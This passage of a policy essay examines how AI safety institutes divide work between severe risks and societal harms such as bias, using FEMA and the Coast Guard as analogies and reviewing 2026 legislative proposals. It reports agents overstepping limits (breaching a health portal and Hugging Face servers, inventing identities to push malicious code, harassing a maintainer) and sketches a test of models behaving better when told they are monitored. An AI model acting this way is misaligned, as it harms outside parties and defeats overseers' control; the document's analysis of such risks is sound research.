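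The evidence about Bush's motives is indirect. He first opposed a new department, then proposed a larger one than anyone else had. Some of his aides saw security risks in the merger, yet the White House even considered including the agencies that regulate nuclear power and aviation. Cohen and colleagues think these choices make little sense unless the White House wanted to affect the older programmes, but they leave it to historians to determine how far Bush planned this.

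There are simpler explanations. A president who wants to limit spending may promise that any reorganisation will be free, and one who fears another attack may want every agency with boats or border inspectors in the same department. Whatever the motive, an agency with new duties and a fixed budget has to cut something, even if nobody wants it to.

### The Coast Guard evidence

The Coast Guard is a good test because it had long done both security and non-security work. It guards ports and intercepts smugglers, but it also rescues sailors, enforces fishing laws and responds to oil spills. Members of both parties feared that moving it into DHS would harm its non-security work, and a House committee voted to keep it out.

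Cuéllar reports that the Coast Guard did much less ordinary work after the attacks. The hours its boats, ships and aircraft spent protecting marine life fell by a third, while hours fell by 43% for marine safety and by 64% for environmental protection. Spending on environmental protection dropped from over $250 million in 2001 to less than $150 million in 2005. The Coast Guard also issued fewer safety and environmental rules, about two a year inside DHS compared with 3.8 a year during most of Clinton's presidency.

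The timing weakens the case against the merger. The reported falls in hours came before the Coast Guard had spent much time in DHS, and the number of new rules had already dropped to about 2.6 a year under Bush. In March 2003, GAO found that activity in many ordinary missions had begun to recover as the first rush of security work eased, though not always fully. The attacks and a president who favoured less regulation probably explain much of the early decline.

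The Coast Guard also received new money, despite Bush's promise. GAO's *Coast Guard Programs* (2004) puts the service's 2003 operating budget 32% above its 2001 level, after adjusting for inflation. But Cuéllar says extra security work and the cost of replacing old ships used up much of the increase.

Vehicle hours are also a weak measure of the two areas with the largest falls. GAO points out that staff do most marine safety and environmental work without ships, boats or aircraft, so the hours miss much of it. Cuéllar doubts this because he thinks inspections depend on the Coast Guard's equipment. Some do, but an officer can also walk aboard a ship in port. The spending figures are therefore better evidence of a decline in environmental work than the hours are.

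Fewer hours did not clearly lead to worse results. The Coast Guard spent 22% fewer hours on search and rescue in 2003 than before the attacks, yet it saved over 87% of mariners in distress, above its 85% target. Hours for enforcing fishing laws fell by 26%, while 97% to 99% of the fishermen it checked were following the rules. The fishing figure is weaker evidence because the Coast Guard measured compliance only on boats it boarded, and other fishermen may have behaved differently. Coast Guard officials credited better technology, intelligence and cooperation with other agencies for the results, but had little data to prove it.

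The rest of DHS also seems to have shifted away from ordinary work. By the department's own figures, the share of its resources going to work other than homeland security fell from 40% in 2003 to 10% in 2006, though part of the drop may reflect changes in how officials labelled programmes.

### How much did the security mission contribute to Katrina?

Katrina struck Louisiana on 29 August 2005 and the levees around New Orleans failed, flooding much of the city. The storm killed 1,326 people and displaced more than 700,000, according to *A Performance Review of FEMA's Disaster Management Activities* (2006) by the DHS Office of Inspector General, the department's internal watchdog.

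Its review supports part of the argument about security. It found that work on terrorism had "overshadowed" work on natural hazards across DHS, and that changes to grants had weakened FEMA's relationship with the states, which it would have to work with in a disaster. FEMA's programme of disaster exercises had deteriorated over a long period, and its plans for a catastrophe were incomplete. FEMA did still plan for hurricanes. In July 2004 it sponsored Hurricane Pam, an exercise that simulated a storm flooding New Orleans, but officials had not finished the resulting plans when Katrina arrived.

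Some of the other failures came from the reorganisation itself rather than the new department's priorities. FEMA was still adjusting to a new national plan that changed who was in charge during a disaster. A merger of agencies to fight floods could have caused the same confusion. FEMA also had too few trained staff, unreliable communications and no good way to track supplies.

The House Select Committee's *A Failure of Initiative* also reports that DHS mistakenly thought the national plan's special procedures for catastrophes applied only to events with little or no warning. Forecasters had been warning about Katrina for days. The mistake may reflect a habit of thinking about terrorist attacks, which usually come without warning, but it could also have been an ordinary misreading of a new document.

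A better FEMA could not have stopped the flooding, because the Army Corps of Engineers had built the levees. The quality of state government also mattered. The Inspector General found that FEMA and state officials made the new command system work better in Mississippi and Alabama, although those states dealt with the same federal agency.

The Coast Guard was doing far more security work than before 2001, yet it rescued nearly half of the 75,000 people stranded in New Orleans, according to a Washington Post report that Cuéllar cites. This suggests that a security mission does not always weaken disaster work. The Coast Guard's boats and helicopters could save people whatever the cause of the disaster. FEMA depended more on plans and relationships with the states, which are easier to neglect between disasters.

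### The 2006 reform

Congress responded with the Post-Katrina Emergency Management Reform Act of October 2006. It kept FEMA inside DHS but restored the agency's responsibility for preparedness, including most grants. It also limited the secretary's power to take away FEMA's functions, required FEMA's head to have experience in emergency management, and made the head the president's main adviser on the subject.

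The reform put FEMA in charge of the large terrorism grant programmes, but their main legal purpose was still addressing terrorism. The DHS Office of Inspector General (2008) reported in March 2008 that the "New FEMA" had made progress in many areas but was not fully prepared for a catastrophe. This was an early test of the reform, because FEMA had been running the grants again for only about a year.

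The Coast Guard, which the reform largely left alone, did not return to its old balance between ordinary and security missions. In the two years before the attacks, it spent an average of 62% of its ship, boat and aircraft hours on ordinary missions. A later DHS report, summarised in *Giving More than 100%* on Chuck Hill's CG Blog, implies that this share fell to about 44%. But total hours had grown by 39% by 2003. If total hours stayed near that level, ordinary missions would have received almost as many hours as before the attacks, and security would have taken most of the growth without permanently reducing ordinary work.

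### What carries over to AI institutes

The UK institute and the US centre had done little work on bias, so that work couldn't decline as much as the ordinary work FEMA and the Coast Guard had done for decades. The theory of hidden cuts doesn't fit these two bodies well either, because both governments were open about the research they didn't want.

When an AI institute chooses security, what is lost is harder to see than it was at FEMA. Fire chiefs could tell GAO what they lacked because fires and floods kept happening. If an institute never builds a programme to test for bias, it has no earlier results to compare with and no established users to complain.

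Most of DHS's 36 capabilities were useful in any disaster. Similarly, an AI institute can use the same researchers, software and access to models to study both hacking and unequal career advice. Security funding can therefore support societal research if the people who control the money allow it. In Alabama, funding rules determined which disaster people practised for, even though the skills were useful in others.

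Dividing responsibility by type of risk also has the same weakness in both cases, because one body was formally responsible for the ordinary risk while another had the best means of dealing with it. Congress left natural disasters to FEMA while most of the new money went to another office. Peter Kyle left bias to his department, which lacked the UK institute's early access to models.

Adding duties without enough money can strain an institute even if it has no societal work to cut. The US centre has many duties and a small budget, so it may neglect work on biological weapons or loss of control.

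## Does work on one kind of risk take resources from the other?

Work on severe risks can take attention, money or political support away from work on societal harms, and the reverse can happen too. Survey experiments have found little competition for public attention. The two kinds of work do compete for money and staff when an institute has a fixed budget and the same people could do either job. Political support seems to depend more on the country and the particular harm than on whether the harm is already happening.

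### Public attention

In 2023 the editors of *Nature* told readers to "stop talking about tomorrow’s AI doomsday when AI poses risks today", a line quoted in *Big bang, low bar*, a reply to the editorial. *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* (2025) splits this kind of argument into steps and questions each one. Critics say, for example, that talk of extinction increases hype and investment in AI, which distract people from present harms. A simpler explanation is that ChatGPT attracted the investment, and that the faster progress made people worry about extinction. Even if the talk brought in money, critics would have to show that the money made anyone neglect present harms.

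In *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, Hoes and Gilardi (2025) tested part of the argument by asking whether reading about AI catastrophes makes people worry less about problems such as bias, misinformation and job losses. They ran three online experiments with a total of 10,800 participants. Some participants read five headlines about AI as a threat to humanity, each with the opening text of the story. Others read five about present harms or five about benefits, and a control group read none. The researchers had ChatGPT rewrite real headlines in the style of The New York Times so that they would differ in subject but not in tone.

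Participants then rated how capable AI was of causing various outcomes, how likely these were within ten years, and how large the impact would be. The catastrophe headlines raised ratings of AI's capability to cause a catastrophe by about a quarter of a point on a five-point scale. The table shows how the same headlines affected ratings of present harms.

| Experiment | Participants | Change in ratings of present harms |
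|---|---|---|
| February 2024 | 3,000 in the US | Capability up 0.18 (five-point scale) |
| May 2024 | 1,500 in the US and 1,500 in the UK | Impact down 0.42, likelihood up 0.36 (ten-point scales) |
| June 2024 | 4,800 in the US | Capability up 0.12 (five-point scale), impact up 0.11 and likelihood up 0.07 (ten-point scales) |

Hoes and Gilardi had registered 69 hypotheses in advance, so they corrected for the chance that some would look true by luck. After the correction, only the February increase was clearly significant. The one result that supports the critics, the fall in perceived impact in May, narrowly missed the usual threshold for significance and did not appear in the larger June experiment.

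These results may not carry over to government agencies. Participants read five headlines and answered straight away, whereas officials' priorities form over years of briefings, lobbying and appointments. The rating scales also let people give every risk a high score, but a director with one vacancy has to choose which risk to hire for. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) notes that the experiments don't settle what happens to funding, expertise and regulatory attention. It also cites Domínguez Hernández and colleagues, who argue that influential plans for governing AI can make documented harms less visible, a claim about institutions that a survey of the public can't refute.

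Some critics make a more moderate complaint. The non-profit AlgorithmWatch says in *Engaging with Long term AI Risk Narratives* (2025) that it takes long-term risks seriously. It objects to the "outsized attention" given to artificial general intelligence, a hypothetical AI with broad human-level abilities, while existing models already need governing.

The British timeline doesn't fit the simplest version of the distraction argument. Leading AI scientists and company heads signed a statement about the risk of extinction from AI in May 2023, and six months later the government founded an institute that included bias among its priorities. Ministers excluded bias in 2025, when they were talking mostly about crime, national security and economic growth.

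### Money and staff

Two programmes compete for money if, when one stops, the director can spend its money on the other.

The British government has planned its institute's budget for four years. Unless ministers add to it, the institute would have to cut other work to fund a new team on bias. The Alignment Project is different, because outside backers may have supplied much of its money. If the institute closed the project, those backers would have no obligation to fund studies of bias instead. Running the project still takes staff time away from the institute's other work.

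In the short term, the two kinds of work also compete less for resources because they need different specialists. A microbiologist who can judge whether a chatbot's anthrax recipe would work and a social psychologist who studies unfair career advice can do little of each other's work. Over several years the two kinds of work do compete, because the director decides which specialist to hire next.

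Engineers, computing power and time with an unreleased model are easier to switch between subjects. Suppose a developer gives an institute ten working days to test a model, and the same engineers need seven for hacking tests and three for weapons tests. They would have no time left to test for bias, however much money the institute had. But repeating the career-advice experiment would be largely automatic and might take them a day. A persuasion study with tens of thousands of participants would not fit into ten days even without the security tests. The size of the trade-off therefore depends on the particular study as well as the kind of risk.

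The count of the UK institute's blog posts gave little sign that work on severe risks had displaced work on societal harms. But the institute was growing, and growth can hide a trade-off because every team can expand at once. Its planned yearly budget is now lower than in 2025–26, so the next few years will be a better test. Even with a steady budget, the institute may shift effort toward work with visible results if ministers reward only those results, as the multitask model predicts.

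### Political support

The fear that work on societal harms makes an institute a target comes mainly from the United States, where the Trump administration cut offices that worked on misinformation. But the US centre had never done much work on bias, and it still lost control of its publications. Ted Cruz had also attacked both officials concerned with catastrophic risks and those who studied discrimination.

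The danger also varies between countries. Canada and Japan promised their institutes more money in 2025 and 2026 while those institutes were still working on bias or fairness.

Drawing attention to visible harms can also win support. Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025) argue in *From Catastrophic to Concrete* that warnings about extinction have not mobilised the public for long. People avoid thinking about death, underestimate how fast exponential growth adds up, and see little connection between extinction and their own lives. The researchers tested messages on 1,063 people and found that concern rises when the messages are about jobs, relationships or mental health. They work for campaign and advocacy groups, which gives them practical experience but also an interest in a message that works. Their tests measured concern, which won't necessarily lead voters to support spending on a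 technical institute.

Their examples don't include bias. An institute might gain support in every party by studying how chatbots affect teenagers' mental health, and lose some support by comparing how a model treats people of different races. British ministers made a similar choice in 2025, when they excluded bias from the institute's work but gave it a team to work on child sexual abuse material. Societal harms can therefore compete with each other for political support, with the less popular ones losing.

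### Is the division partly false?

Some researchers think the competition between the two kinds of work rests on a poor distinction. In *Bridging near- and long-term concerns about AI*, Cave and Ó hÉigeartaigh argue that each side has reasons to take the other's work seriously. Policies and research collaborations for today's problems could shape how governments handle much more powerful AI. People working on today's problems could also use the forecasts and contingency plans of people focused on the long term.

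Prunkl and Whittlestone (2020), in *Beyond Near- and Long-Term*, replace the two labels with four questions:

- **Capabilities:** does the research concern today's AI or much more advanced systems?
- **Impacts:** does it look at immediate effects or distant ones?
- **Certainty:** are the effects well understood or speculative?
- **Extremity:** does it cover harms of every size or give priority to the largest?

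An unfair algorithm that companies use today might increase inequality for generations, so current capabilities can have distant impacts. Prunkl and Whittlestone worry that researchers overlook such cases when they think in terms of two camps. This division also leads people to misread each other. For example, when the philosopher Nick Bostrom warned about superhuman AI, the computer scientist Oren Etzioni responded with a survey in which experts didn't expect it soon. Bostrom's argument didn't depend on it arriving soon.

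#### Harms that accumulate

Kasirzadeh (2024), in *Two Types of AI Existential Risk*, argues that societal harms could themselves lead to a catastrophe. Most discussion of existential risk is about a "decisive" event, such as a superintelligent system escaping control. Kasirzadeh adds an "accumulative" path, in which many smaller disruptions weaken economies, political institutions and public trust until one more shock causes an irreversible collapse.

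The paper illustrates this with a scenario set in 2040. Years of AI manipulation, surveillance and job losses have left people distrustful and markets fragile. An AI-driven cyber-attack then cuts power on three continents. The blackouts crash the economy, people no longer know what to believe, and governments preoccupied with crises at home can't coordinate a response. Regional conflicts grow into larger wars.

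One objection is that civilisations have collapsed before without ending humanity. Kasirzadeh replies that the modern world is much more closely connected, and points to how quickly COVID-19 disrupted it. The pandemic showed that shocks can spread widely, but the world also recovered from much of that disruption. Another objection is that nobody could track so many interacting harms. Kasirzadeh proposes building systems to monitor early warning signs, which would need considerable development.

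The scenario is a thought experiment, so it can't show how likely such a collapse is. *Current and Near-Term AI as a Potential Existential Risk Factor* (2022) similarly treats present harms as factors that worsen other existential risks, and calls for estimates of the relative likelihoods. Kasirzadeh also accepts that some social risks have no existential implications. The argument gives an institute focused on catastrophes a good reason to study persuasion or economic disruption, but a weaker reason to study biased career advice, which matters mainly because it is unfair to the people who receive it.

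#### Choosing the next project

Despite these connections, a director with enough money for one more project still has to choose between, say, containing AI agents and measuring discrimination. Prunkl and Whittlestone accept that working on the most extreme effects is somewhat in tension with working on the best-understood ones. They also say people's priorities differ because of their moral beliefs, such as whether to help the worst off first, and their expectations about how fast AI will improve.

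Kasirzadeh's two paths also need different institutions. Decisive risks need central control of the most advanced AI, while accumulating risks need many bodies that watch particular sectors and share what they find. Kasirzadeh wants researchers to give equal attention to both. That would mean moving resources if one kind of risk now gets more.

### One test design for two risks

Some methods can serve both kinds of research. In the British career-advice experiment, researchers changed one fact about a teenager and kept everything else the same, so a large, consistent difference in the advice must have come from that fact.

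Researchers could use the same design to study loss of control by changing a different fact, such as whether they tell the model that someone is monitoring it. They would give it a task with a rule against using certain files, run each version 100 times and count how often it broke the rule. If it broke the rule twice when told about the monitoring and 30 times otherwise, the 28-point gap would suggest that the model behaves better when told it is being monitored.

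The two studies could share software, computing power and statistical methods, so the second would cost less than the first. But they would need some different expertise, because one involves deciding which differences in career advice are unfair, and the other involves judging whether breaking a rule about files is evidence of more dangerous behaviour.

Kasirzadeh's other example is interpretability, which means working out why a model produces a particular output. Researchers developed interpretable models partly to deal with social risks such as unfair decisions. Others now study a model's internal workings in detail because they worry about existential risks.

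### When AI agents harmed real people

Several incidents in 2026 turned loss of control from a mostly predicted danger into something that affected particular people and organisations.

In February, Scott Shambaugh, a volunteer who helps maintain the charting software Matplotlib, rejected code from an AI agent. The agent replied with a blog post accusing him of prejudice (Willison, 2026). *Malicious AI* (Schneier, 2026) reproduces a summary in which Shambaugh wrote that the agent had acted autonomously to damage his reputation and shame him into accepting the code. One of Schneier's readers objected that nobody could know this without seeing the agent's instructions. The agent's operator later came forward, according to a post listed by the AI Incident Database.

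The post could damage Shambaugh's reputation whether the operator or the agent chose to attack him. It was harassment with a new tool if the operator asked for it, and a small loss of control if the agent did it against the operator's wishes.

The next incidents affected larger organisations. In June, an OpenAI agent researching public medical spending got into files on a statistics portal belonging to Medicare, Australia's public health insurance programme. The government's own systems did not detect the breach, and officials learned of it only on 10 September, according to Cyprus Mail's *OpenAI agent hacks Australian government health portal* (2026). OpenAI said it found no evidence that the agent had accessed patient records.

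In July, OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. According to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026), the agents ran their own code on 41 of its production servers and gained full control of at least one machine. They also reached credentials and some internal data. The Record reported that Hugging Face found no evidence of tampering with its public models or datasets.

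The UK's AI Security Institute caused an incident itself later that month. It ran hacking challenges 122 times with seven models, and in ten of those runs agents took unauthorised action on the live internet. The institute counted 19 such actions, 17 of them by Anthropic's Mythos 5. In the worst case, the agent invented online identities and used them to press a volunteer to accept malicious code into an open-source project, but the volunteer refused. According to the technical paper quoted by Willison, the institute knew of no resulting harm and was unsure how far the model understood that its targets were real. Scientific American reported that the institute had not expected behaviour this serious.

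When Prunkl and Whittlestone wrote in 2020, most people would have placed loss of control at the far end of all four of their scales, as a speculative, extreme danger from advanced AI in the distant future. By the end of 2026, existing systems were already exceeding their limits, with immediate and documented effects, and only the extreme version of the danger was still speculative. None of these incidents came close to a catastrophe, and a break-in at one company doesn't show that an agent could overpower a government.

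Work on containing agents now also protects volunteers, companies and health agencies from present harm. This weakens the case that all work on loss of control competes with helping people today, though containing agents does not help someone who gets worse career advice because of their parents' income. The two kinds of work also rely on more similar evidence than before, because researchers now need incident reports to study loss of control as well as societal harms.

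## How could a small institute divide its capacity, and what would protect the choice?

An institute that can't study everything should put its next researcher where that person would reduce harm the most. The best place depends partly on how much work other bodies do, so the right division can change even when the risks stay the same. Most proposals in Congress and Parliament at the end of 2026 would strengthen testing for severe risks, but few would protect work on societal harms.

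### What to weigh

The size of a risk depends on how much harm it could do and how likely it is. Biased career advice probably reaches many people but does limited harm to each of them. A biological attack could kill enormous numbers of people, but nobody can estimate its probability well. Comparing the two requires a value judgement as well as evidence. According to the Society for Computers & Law's *House of Commons Select Committee calls for an AI Safety and Security Bill*, the House of Commons business committee wants ministers, who answer to Parliament, to decide which risks society should accept. The institute would supply technical evidence.

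A large risk is a poor research priority if more research is unlikely to reduce it. A developer who accepts a finding about biased advice may fix the problem fairly quickly. Loss of control is harder to address because the UK institute's directors see no reliable evidence that current safety techniques will work on much more capable models. That could mean the problem is too difficult for a small institute, or that early work on it is especially valuable.

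Governments also have to do some of the work themselves. MeriTalk's *Gottheimer Pushes Mandatory AI Reviews, CISA Resources* reports that Josh Gottheimer, a Democratic congressman, argues that outside testers lack the capacity and security clearances to replace government reviews. This is a reason for an institute to put tests for weapons and hacking ahead of tests for bias, although early access to models helps with both.

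The last consideration is who else covers the subject. Britain has at least 13 regulators whose remits touch on AI, according to Computer Weekly's *Lack of resources greatest hurdle for regulating AI, MPs told*. In October 2025, Baroness Lloyd said on the government's behalf that existing regulators should oversee most AI at the point of use, under rules such as equality and data protection law. In the United States, states do much of this work. Random Lengths News' *California Strengthens Nation-Leading AI Safety Standards* (2026) lists California laws on companion chatbots, deepfakes, privacy and workers.

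However, a remit doesn't guarantee that anyone does the work. British regulators told a parliamentary committee in February 2026 that new powers would not be enough without more money and closer cooperation.

### An illustrative allocation

The numbers in this example are invented. An institute has 100 staff to divide between bias and security, which it considers equally important. Other organisations already have 80 people working on bias and 20 on security.

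Returns are logarithmic, which means that each extra person adds less than the one before, and doubling the staff on a subject always adds the same value. If the institute puts b people on bias, the value of all the work is:

ln(80 + b) + ln(20 + 100 − b)

The benefit of adding one person to a subject is roughly 1 divided by the number already working on it. Moving someone from bias to security therefore helps as long as security has fewer people in total. With 200 people altogether, the best split is 100 on each subject, so the institute should put 20 of its own staff on bias and 80 on security.

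The table shows how the answer changes under other assumptions. Outside security staff stay at 20 throughout.

| Assumptions | Institute staff on bias | Institute staff on security |
|---|---|---|
| 80 outside staff on bias, equal weights | 20 | 80 |
| 30 outside staff on bias, equal weights | 45 | 55 |
| 80 outside staff on bias, each half as useful because they lack early access, equal weights | 40 | 60 |
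| 80 outside staff on bias, security has 60% of the weight | 0 | 100 |
| 30 outside staff on bias, security has 60% of the weight | 30 | 70 |

If the subjects have unequal weights, each one's share of all staff, inside and outside the institute, should match its weight. If security has 60% of the weight and bias 40%, 80 of the 200 people should work on bias, and outside organisations already supply them. The institute could then reasonably leave bias to others, as British ministers told theirs to do. But if the outside staff on bias fell to 30, the total would fall to 150, and the institute would need 30 of its own people on bias to keep the share at 40%. Leaving bias to others therefore makes sense only if they continue the work.

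Cuts to bias research at other bodies would also affect security. When the outside bias staff fall from 80 to 30 and the two subjects have equal weights, the institute moves 25 people from security to bias. Each subject then has 75 people instead of 100. Even someone who cares only about security has a reason to want other bodies to keep studying bias, if the institute would otherwise have to fill the gap.

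Work on societal harms outside the institutes has proved fragile. The Trump administration cancelled research grants in 2025, and the EU delayed its main rules on biased hiring software. In June 2026 two members of Congress proposed overriding state AI laws for three years (Kelley, 2026, *Lawmakers propose AI framework that would preempt state laws for 3 years*).

The calculation treats staff as interchangeable. It leaves out research that serves both subjects and the possibility that a very small team never finishes anything. A real institute would have to estimate how many outsiders work on each risk, and repeat the estimate as programmes open and close.

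### Four ways to protect a division of work

A government could keep its institute focused on security and create a separate body for societal harms. That body's managers would have no security mission to put first, which addresses Biber's worry about secondary goals. A political attack on one body might also leave the other unharmed. But the harms body would need its own engineers and its own access to unreleased models, and companies could refuse that access. Subjects such as persuasion would not clearly belong to either body. As a compromise, the institute could run a few of the harms body's quicker tests whenever it got access to a new model.

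A single broad institute, the kind the British government planned in 2023, could share engineers, software and model access between subjects. Its director could move people quickly when a new danger appeared or outside work ended, but could also move them for bad reasons, such as pressure to produce results that ministers will notice.

Ring-fencing means reserving money for one purpose so that managers can't spend it on another. It is simplest to introduce when a budget is growing. In October 2026 the British government promised its institute an additional £120 million, AFP reported. The increase should reverse the fall in yearly funding that the earlier four-year plan implied. Reserving 5% of the new money for societal harms would provide £6 million without taking money from existing teams. That is more than the maximum combined value of the institute's first 20 Systemic AI Safety Grants.

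A fixed share can become outdated. In the example, reserving 20 of the institute's 100 posts for bias is right when outsiders supply 80 people, but too few when they supply 30. Managers could also meet the target by relabelling work. The UK institute already describes some of its fraud research as societal resilience, so it could spend a budget for societal harms without testing for bias. A reserved budget also doesn't guarantee time with an unreleased model.

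The strongest formal protection is a statutory duty, a task that the law requires an institute to carry out. A minister couldn't remove it simply by announcing a change, and legislators could ask why the work hadn't been done. But a president can leave the posts empty while the legal duty remains, as happened with the White House pandemic office.

A law can also lock in the wrong priorities. The six duties that Howard Lutnick gave the US centre in June 2025 don't mention loss of control. If Congress had made them the centre's only legal duties, it might have lacked the authority to write its guidance on AI agents 16 months later. A duty to test for one kind of bias could become outdated if developers solved that problem and a worse one appeared.

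A duty to explain would be more flexible than a list of risks. The law could require an institute to publish, every two years, how it divides its staff, its reasons, and its estimate of what other bodies are doing. Ministers could still change the priorities, but they would have to do so openly. An institute might publish only a few vague pages, so the law would need to require numbers, though it could let the institute report its most sensitive security projects as a single total.

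### Proposals in December 2026

| Proposal | Position in early December 2026 | Risks it mainly covers |
|---|---|---|
| House bill to put the US centre into law | Committee approved it in June, no sign of a later vote | Security |
| Senate bill to put the US centre into law | Introduced in February, no sign of a later vote | Security, with some work on synthetic content |
| Move the US centre out of NIST | House bill asks for a study | Not specified |
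| Mandatory testing by the NSA | Introduced in November | Hacking and weapons |
| Legal basis for the UK institute | Researchers and lawmakers want it, but there is no government bill | Not specified |
| Separate British AI regulator | Business committee recommended it in November | High-risk AI |
| One British body for the whole AI supply chain | Human rights committee recommended it in September | Harms to human rights |
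| Wider British role in assurance | Two outside analysts proposed it in November | Depends on the standards |

American bills that don't pass before the new Congress meets in January 2027 will lapse, and their sponsors will have to introduce them again.

#### Putting the US centre into law

The House science committee voted unanimously on 25 June for a bill by Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, according to Roll Call's *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science* (2026). The bill would authorise $20 million a year for the centre from 2027 to 2032 and rename it the Center for AI Security and Innovation, its fourth name. Congress would still have to provide the money in separate spending laws.

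Obernolte called that amount "insufficient" and offered, then withdrew, an amendment to raise it to $100 million. He also withdrew an amendment to remove a cap on how many "critical technical experts" the centre could hire. Transformer explains that a House rule keeps such bills from exceeding a ceiling, then $20 million, set by the appropriations committee.

MeriTalk reports that the Senate's bipartisan Future of AI Innovation Act would require NIST to develop safeguards against chemical, biological, radiological and cyber threats, and standards for detecting and watermarking synthetic content. The second requirement would restore some of the first institute's work on fake images and video. MeriTalk's summary mentions no work on discrimination.

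A legal basis would make the centre harder to abolish and could help it recruit people who want a stable job, but it would do less to protect the centre's influence. Donald Trump created the Super Intelligence Force by announcement in October 2026, and Hindustan Times reported that it answers directly to him and his chief of staff. A president could keep the centre open and still make important decisions elsewhere.

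Writing the centre's present duties into law could also make it harder to add societal harms later. On the same day, the House committee approved a separate bill that would direct NIST to support research on where digital content comes from. This would keep the current arrangement, in which the centre concentrates on security and other parts of NIST do most of the societal work.

#### Moving the centre out of NIST

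Obernolte's bill also asks for a study of whether the centre should become another office or a standalone agency within the Commerce Department. A larger draft bill by Obernolte and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, would move the centre out of NIST and have it license the organisations that audit AI models. Developers would need a licensed auditor but wouldn't have to follow the auditor's recommendations, according to Transformer.

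Independence from NIST could give the centre more authority and a clearer claim to its own budget. If it moved to the Department of Energy, as some lawmakers have suggested, it would gain national security resources and closer links to government supercomputers. But it would no longer be close to NIST's researchers on face recognition and harmful bias. If it moved within the Commerce Department, it would still answer to a department whose main job is to promote growth.

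#### Security tests and state laws

Gottheimer's American AI Security Act, introduced with the New York Republican Mike Lawler, would require developers to give the National Security Agency access to powerful models before release. The agency would have 30 days to test them, extendable by another 30, and developers would generally have to follow its recommendations. This would make access compulsory, which neither the UK institute nor the US centre can do alone. But the tests would cover only serious cyber threats and chemical, biological or radiological weapons, leaving out bias and much of the risk of losing control of AI.

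Other bills would add security work. MeriTalk's *Bipartisan Bill Would Task NIST With AI Cyber Defense Standards* reports that one would have NIST write voluntary standards to stop foreign competitors from extracting the capabilities of American models. ExecutiveGov's *House Republicans Introduce Bills to Address AI Cyberthreats* reports that another would create a board inside CISA to investigate major cyber incidents, including AI attacks. If these bodies received enough staff, the centre would have a stronger case for working on something else.

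Federal limits on state laws would have the opposite effect, because states do much of the American work on societal harms. The draft by Obernolte and Trahan included the three-year override, which most Democrats thought was too broad. Lau and colleagues wrote on 1 December that Trahan was reworking another Obernolte-Trahan bill, the FRONTIER Act, so that it would override only state laws weaker than the federal one.

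Democrats will control both houses from January, but they can't pass an AI law alone. Wiblin points out in *A plan for how the new Congress saves us from AI disaster* that most bills need 60 votes in the Senate, and overriding a veto takes 67 there and 290 in the House. Democrats have 56 senators and at least 259 representatives. A bill for the centre may be easier to pass than binding rules for companies, since the House committee's vote was unanimous.

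#### Moving audits outside government

Even a strong law may not make an American agency independent. The Federation of American Scientists' *We Need An Independent AI Evaluation Clearinghouse* (2026) argues that recent Supreme Court decisions have left federal agencies more exposed to partisan influence. It proposes a federal clearinghouse that would accredit private auditors and assign them to companies, so companies couldn't choose their own. Developers who opted in would pay fees to fund the system.

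Private auditors could cover bias as well as security, and a change of president would disrupt them less than it would a government laboratory. But companies could decline to join, and the government would still oversee the clearinghouse. Its minimum standards would determine whether auditors had to look for societal harms.

#### A legal basis for the UK institute, or a separate regulator?

At an event in Parliament in September 2026, researchers and lawmakers called for the UK institute to have a basis in law (Figueiredo, 2026, *UK needs regulation to tackle superintelligent AI, researchers, lawmakers say*). A law could give the institute a right to test models and make its remit harder to change, but it could also make the 2025 exclusion of bias permanent. If the institute could punish companies, their engineers might be less willing to discuss weaknesses with it.

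The Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee's *Guardrails for growth* (2026) tries to avoid that last problem by separating research from enforcement. The institute would remain a source of expertise, while a new regulator could require independent checks of developers' safety claims, pause dangerous training and stop a release. The committee found ten gaps in British safeguards, the first being the lack of any definition of acceptable harm. The regulator would have a reason to ask for bias tests if ministers included discrimination in that definition, but the new law would reinforce the present division if they defined harm only as attacks and accidents.

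The Joint Committee on Human Rights starts from the people AI affects. It wants a new body with "teeth" to oversee the whole AI supply chain, as Woollacott (2026) reported in *Human rights committee calls for new AI safety law*. Its inquiry covered the development and use of AI, according to the UK Parliament's *Human Rights and the Regulation of AI*. In evidence to the UK Parliament, one witness had warned that the government's planned bill would cover "tomorrow’s models, not today’s". Holmes, a member of the House of Lords with his own AI bill, similarly argues in *the urgent need for uk ai legislation now* for one law across the economy, based on human rights.

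One body could follow a biased hiring tool from the developer to the employer, whereas today several regulators might each see only part of the problem. Of the British proposals, this one gives work on societal harms the most protection. But a body responsible for everything from hiring software to AI agents would also have to set priorities, on a larger scale, and fear of a catastrophe could still lead it to assign most of its staff to preventing one. It might also take experts from the 13 existing regulators, which know how AI works in areas such as medicine and finance.

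The government has promised less than either committee wants. On 12 October Kanishka Narayan, the AI minister, announced amendments to a cybersecurity bill. The amendments would help protect organisations from loss of control and AI-powered attacks, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *UK Government Announces Sweeping New AI Security Plans*. Nuala Polo of the Ada Lovelace Institute replied that there was "no new regulatory power, no timetable and no obligation on AI developers" (IT Pro's *UK's AI minister promises greater safeguards in the face of advanced AI*). The plans do not specifically address bias.

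#### Widening the UK institute's work into assurance

Cavanaugh and Camilleri suggest that the UK institute could help private firms become trusted testers of AI. The firms could all use the institute's free software, Inspect, and the institute could help write the requirements for testing AI in critical infrastructure. Britain's national accreditation body would then certify the firms. This goes beyond the institute's present remit, so ministers would have to widen it.

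This could greatly increase the number of people testing AI. Cavanaugh and Camilleri estimate that the British industry has about 12,500 jobs. If 1% of its workers tested models for bias, they would outnumber the illustrative institute's 100 staff. The work would also continue if American officials again delayed the institute's access to new models.

But testing firms run the tests their customers pay for, and a company that sells a chatbot may not want to pay for evidence that the chatbot treats poorer teenagers unfairly. Ministers could create demand for bias tests by requiring them for AI that the government buys. Certification could also make customers think the institute had approved a product.

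Cavanaugh and Camilleri themselves warn against overstretching the technical staff. Two weeks after they wrote, Andy Burnham offered the institute's expertise to other countries, and 10 Downing Street said it would publish details of new international standards before the next G20 meeting. Each promise may be sensible, but the same engineers can't test models, advise foreign governments and train private auditors at once. A wider mandate without extra staff would leave even less time for subjects ministers don't ask about.
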